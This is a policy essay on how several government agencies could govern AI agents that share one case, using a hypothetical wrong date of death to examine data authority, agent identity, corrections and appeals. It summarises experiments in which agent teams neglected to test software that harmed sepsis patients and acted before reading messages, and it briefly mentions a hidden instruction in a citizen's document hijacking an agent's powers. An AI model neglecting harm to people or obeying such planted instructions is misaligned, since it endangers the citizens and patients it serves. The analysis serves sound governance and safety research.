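The registry needs a legal basis for each data transfer. A law may let it tell the pension agency that George has died, but the survivor's claim also requires facts about Helen, such as her income and bank account. The EU's data protection regulation covers Helen's information, though not information about the dead. Helen could authorise the claim herself if someone asked her first.

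Lawyers can check a fixed data feed once because it sends the same fields every time, but an agent may decide partway through a case that it needs another document. The agencies could limit the data exchanged by listing the fields that each recipient may get and having software block everything else.

The Australian Government requires agencies to set up secure, efficient and reliable data exchange between agents. Its suggested measures include authentication, encryption, audit logs and controls based on how sensitive the data is. These measures protect information in transit but do not give an agency any new authority to share it. They also would not have stopped the wrong date from reaching all four agencies.

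### Whose risk rating applies

Each agency would normally assess the risk of its own part of the process. The registry might rate its agent as low-risk because the agent only passes on facts, while the benefits office would rate closing a claim as much riskier. The strictest controls would then apply at the benefits office, which cannot easily tell that the date is wrong, and the weakest at the registry, which could have checked it.

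The DTA tells agencies to monitor the whole agentic system, including agents and tools in external systems. But its criteria on governance, design and data exchange include no method for reconciling two agencies' risk ratings.

One solution is to give a shared fact the same rating as the highest-rated decision that depends on it. The registry would then have to compare each date of death with the doctor's certificate before its agent sent anything. If each check took two minutes and the registry handled 50,000 deaths a year, the checks would take about 1,670 hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time clerk.

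### Whose identity the agent carries

When the agent opens a claim, the benefits office needs to know whether it is acting for the registry or for Helen. The registry has no right to claim her benefit, and Helen has no power to cancel a driving licence. If one account had both sets of permissions, a hidden instruction in one of Helen's documents could make the agent misuse the registry's powers. It would be safer to give the agent a separate credential for each step, stating which agent it is, the person or body it acts for, the case and when the credential expires.

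The DTA requires each agent to have a unique identity "within a system". This leaves open whether the benefits office must recognise an identity issued by the registry or can set its own conditions.

The DTA also recommends that the orchestration layer manage new standards for connecting agents, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Agent2Agent lets agents from different suppliers exchange tasks and results. With a common protocol, the pension agency's software could process the registry's request to stop George's pension, but the agency would still have to establish that the registry was entitled to make it.

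Helen might also use a commercial assistant to file the claim. Parazzoli and Monge point out that a government can't choose the model behind such an agent, see its instructions or tell whether the citizen intended what it submitted. They see two possible compromises. People could use their own tools but prove who they are through a government identity system, or governments could admit only certified agents through controlled gateways.

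### Who can stop and reverse each step

By the time Helen gets the pension agency's letter, the registry's agent has finished its work, so stopping it would achieve nothing. The later steps belong to other agencies:

| Step | Who can stop or reverse it | What may remain after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax notice | Tax office | A final bill that covers the wrong period |
| Pension stopped | Pension agency | Bills Helen could not pay in March |
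| Licence cancelled | Licensing authority | Little, because George no longer needs it |
| Survivor's claim closed | Benefits office | Weeks without the money, or a missed appeal deadline |

Australia's requirements for kill switches and fail-safes apply to the system an agency designs, so they do not give the registry power to halt a debt collection at the pension agency. If the registry restores the right date in its own database, the other four agencies may still have the wrong one.

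Corrections therefore need their own procedure. The registry could send each recipient a notice that identifies the original message, and each recipient could reply with a list of the decisions it has reopened. Without those replies, the registry would not know whether recipients had acted on the correction.

Digital NSW warns that one agent can make a mistake that others copy or accept without question, which creates false agreement. An official who finds the date 3 January in five databases might take this as strong evidence that the date is correct, even though four of the entries were copied from the first. Digital NSW's guide recommends safeguards against cascading failures, but it doesn't specify which agency the system owner should come from when a workflow crosses several.

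### Where the family appeals

Helen could appeal to the pension agency about the debt and to the benefits office about the claim, but officials at both could reply that they used the registered date. The registry can correct the date but can't pay her. She may lose if she appeals while the record still says January, but she may miss the appeal deadline if she waits for the correction.

The agent frameworks largely leave appeals to other laws, which usually cover one agency's decision at a time. A better rule for shared services would pause every related deadline once Helen disputes the date, and require each agency to reopen its decision when the registry corrects the date. Each letter should also tell her where the date came from. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that it may be impossible to divide the blame fairly, but Helen doesn't need that settled as long as one agency takes her case and the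 others act on the result.

### The OECD group and Japan's shared skills

Governments have started to discuss these problems together. In September 2026 the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, part of an OECD body for senior digital officials, said in *Governing with agentic AI* that it wants to work out what governing with agents should look like in practice. Its members note that their administrative traditions, laws and technical capacities differ, but agree that AI is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it. The statement represents its authors' views, not official OECD policy.

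Aldane's *OECD: ‘institutional incoherence’ undermining digital ambitions* reports that an OECD study found a lack of connection between governments' individual digital initiatives, policies and components. This problem may also affect AI agents, since they rely on the same databases and rules.

Japan is trying to share working methods through reusable skills that officials write for Gennai's agents. In May 2026 the Digital Agency set out a plan to spread these skills from individual officials to their organisations and then to all central ministries. The marketplace where officials would share and rate the skills was still being designed that September, according to Digital Agency slides.

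A shared skill for handling deaths could have every ministry's agent check the date of death against the death certificate. This would make their methods more consistent, but it wouldn't give a ministry the authority to obtain the certificate. A skill that follows one ministry's rules on information may also break another's. The slides don't explain how a later correction would reach copies that officials have customised.

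The same slides list unresolved technical issues between national and local government, including identity management, access to data, responsibility for faults and how national and local agents would work together. All four would arise in a Japanese version of Helen's case, because families in Japan register deaths with a municipality, while the public pension system is national.

### Data exchange and agent identity

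Estonia has the best-known infrastructure for sharing records between agencies. Its data exchange layer, X-Road, has been in use since 2001. Each institution keeps its own database and connects to the others through a security server, which encrypts, signs and records messages. The institution that holds the data decides which others may use each of its services.

With a system like X-Road, Helen's benefits office could prove that the date came from the registry and that nobody had altered it on the way. If the office looked up the date each time instead of storing a copy, it would also see the correction at once. But the system would not detect that the clerk had typed the wrong month, or reopen a claim that the office had already closed.

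Estonia is also deploying Bürokratt, a digital assistant that Parazzoli and Monge describe as built on decades of work to connect the country's systems. Bürokratt is designed as a network, so a person can reach services from several institutions through one conversation. This would help Helen find the right office, but it wouldn't by itself determine which office must compensate her.

Few countries may be ready for agents to use their services directly. Parazzoli and Monge cite a World Bank-led benchmark of 166 countries. In every one, AI systems were better at describing public services than agents were at reaching them, and the gap was no smaller in richer countries.

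In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, control their access and link their actions to the people who authorised them. The paper discusses adapting existing standards such as OAuth, which lets someone give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. A credential of this kind could show the benefits office that the agent was acting for Helen and was allowed only to file a claim. NIST's project focuses on agents within an organisation, and a technical standard could not settle which powers one agency should accept from another.

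### Experiments with teams of agents

Adding more agents does not necessarily mean more of them will look for mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents favoured.

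Each team had a manager and eight programmers, and the researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A department therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the team's results on another task.

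The main cause in the sepsis task appears to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between single agents and teams, but for much less of the difference in the news task.

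Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety or report concerns to the manager. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with power to change any programmer's files, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Adding a safety document written by the manager increased the gain to 32 points.

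In that experiment, the agents worked towards shared goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different person but used a common resource. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings and compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone. The results for Claude Opus 5, when team members could communicate, were:

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | What helped the team |
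| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Programmers share testing machines before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic | 84.3% success | 70.5% | Instructions to book a same-day visit before ending the call |
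| Friends share an order or a booking | Met a particular request about twice as often as the team | – | Blocking the final order until the agent had read its messages |

The clinic scenarios are the closest to Helen's case, because facts about a patient sometimes arrived over several calls. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed these patients, at least one agent had all the necessary facts by the end, so sharing the information was often not enough to make an agent act on it. With the new instructions, the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose to 95.3 per cent, higher than the single agent's.

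In at least 94 per cent of completed shared orders across four models, the agent placing the order had been sent the particular request. But the request was in the material that agent was working from only 47 to 67 per cent of the time, because agents often ordered before the message reached them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked ordering while messages were unread. With the block, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 teams met the request, compared with 46 per cent when the cases were rerun unchanged. Appointing a lead to place the order made almost no difference.

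Similarly, the pension agency's agent could send Helen a demand for money minutes before it reads the registry's correction. The agency could have software check for corrections right before any action that takes money from someone or closes a claim.

Agents can also coordinate badly because they are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents divided requests between two services. They could complete eight jobs if at least six requests went to one service and at least two to the other. Groups using five different models left some of this capacity unused. With two of the models, groups did better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service about as often overall in both cases. Agencies that use the same model and react to the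 same death notice could all contact one office at once and leave another idle.

### How far these teams resemble agencies

The experiments are better evidence of how coordination can fail than of how often it will fail in government. The simulated teams had no officials who might notice a strange date, no statutory duties and no appeals. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, with the same model for every agent in a team. AI models helped write the scenarios in *Worse Together* and judged some of the agents' behaviour, though software scored the main results.

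The sepsis team was also more unified than a government. Its members shared goals and a workspace, so a safety lead could repair another agent's work directly. Helen's pension agency and benefits office have separate databases and legal powers, and the registry should not be able to award her a benefit by editing their records. Agents serving different people are a closer match for agencies with different duties, but those people competed for money, time or places, whereas George's tax office and licensing authority are not competing.

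These differences could make real services safer or more dangerous than the simulated ones. An experienced pensions official might question a payment that continued for two months after a death. But a correction that took seconds in an experiment could take weeks to pass through five agencies.

### A lead agency, a central platform or written agreements

Governments could organise the work in three ways:

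| Question | Lead agency | Central platform | Written agreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority to share data | Still needs a legal basis | Still needs a legal basis | Can list lawful transfers but not override a statute |
| Risk rating | The lead proposes one for the whole service | Software can enforce a minimum | The agencies negotiate one |
| Agent's identity | The lead issues it, if others accept it | All agencies recognise the same system | Each agency agrees whose credentials to accept |
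| Stopping and reversing | The lead coordinates, but may lack power to give orders | Staff can stop every agent on the platform, but not undo legal decisions | Can set deadlines for corrections |
| Appeals | One contact for the family | No route unless someone adds one | Can name a contact and, where the law allows, pause deadlines |

A lead agency would help Helen most directly, because she would not have to find out which database contained the mistake. The sepsis experiment supports making someone responsible for the whole result, but also suggests that the lead needs the power to act. In government, this could be the power to pause other agencies' actions. If Helen disputed the date, the lead could suspend the pension debt and the closure of her claim, but each agency would still make its own final decision. Some debts would take longer to collect, and people might dispute dates to gain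 time, so the pause would need a limit.

A central platform could send corrections to every agency at once and keep a single record of what happened. *Worse Together* also offers some support for having one agent handle a whole case, since the single agent usually outperformed the teams. But an agent with access to tax, pension, licensing and benefit records would be an attractive target for attackers, and a mistake in its permissions could expose all of those records. A platform could avoid this by passing messages between agencies without giving any one agent access to every database.

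Written agreements are the easiest to start with, because agencies can often make them without a new law or computer system. A single agreement among all five agencies would be better than a separate one for each pair, which would require ten agreements whose definitions and deadlines could conflict. Helen probably couldn't enforce the agreement in court, so her rights to a correction and an appeal should be in legislation.

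For this service, the agencies should probably begin with a common agreement that makes one of them the lead and lets it impose a hold. They could later add a platform for identities, logs and corrections. Before launch, they could register a fictional death with the wrong date in a test system, correct the date, and measure how long all four recipients take to reopen their decisions.
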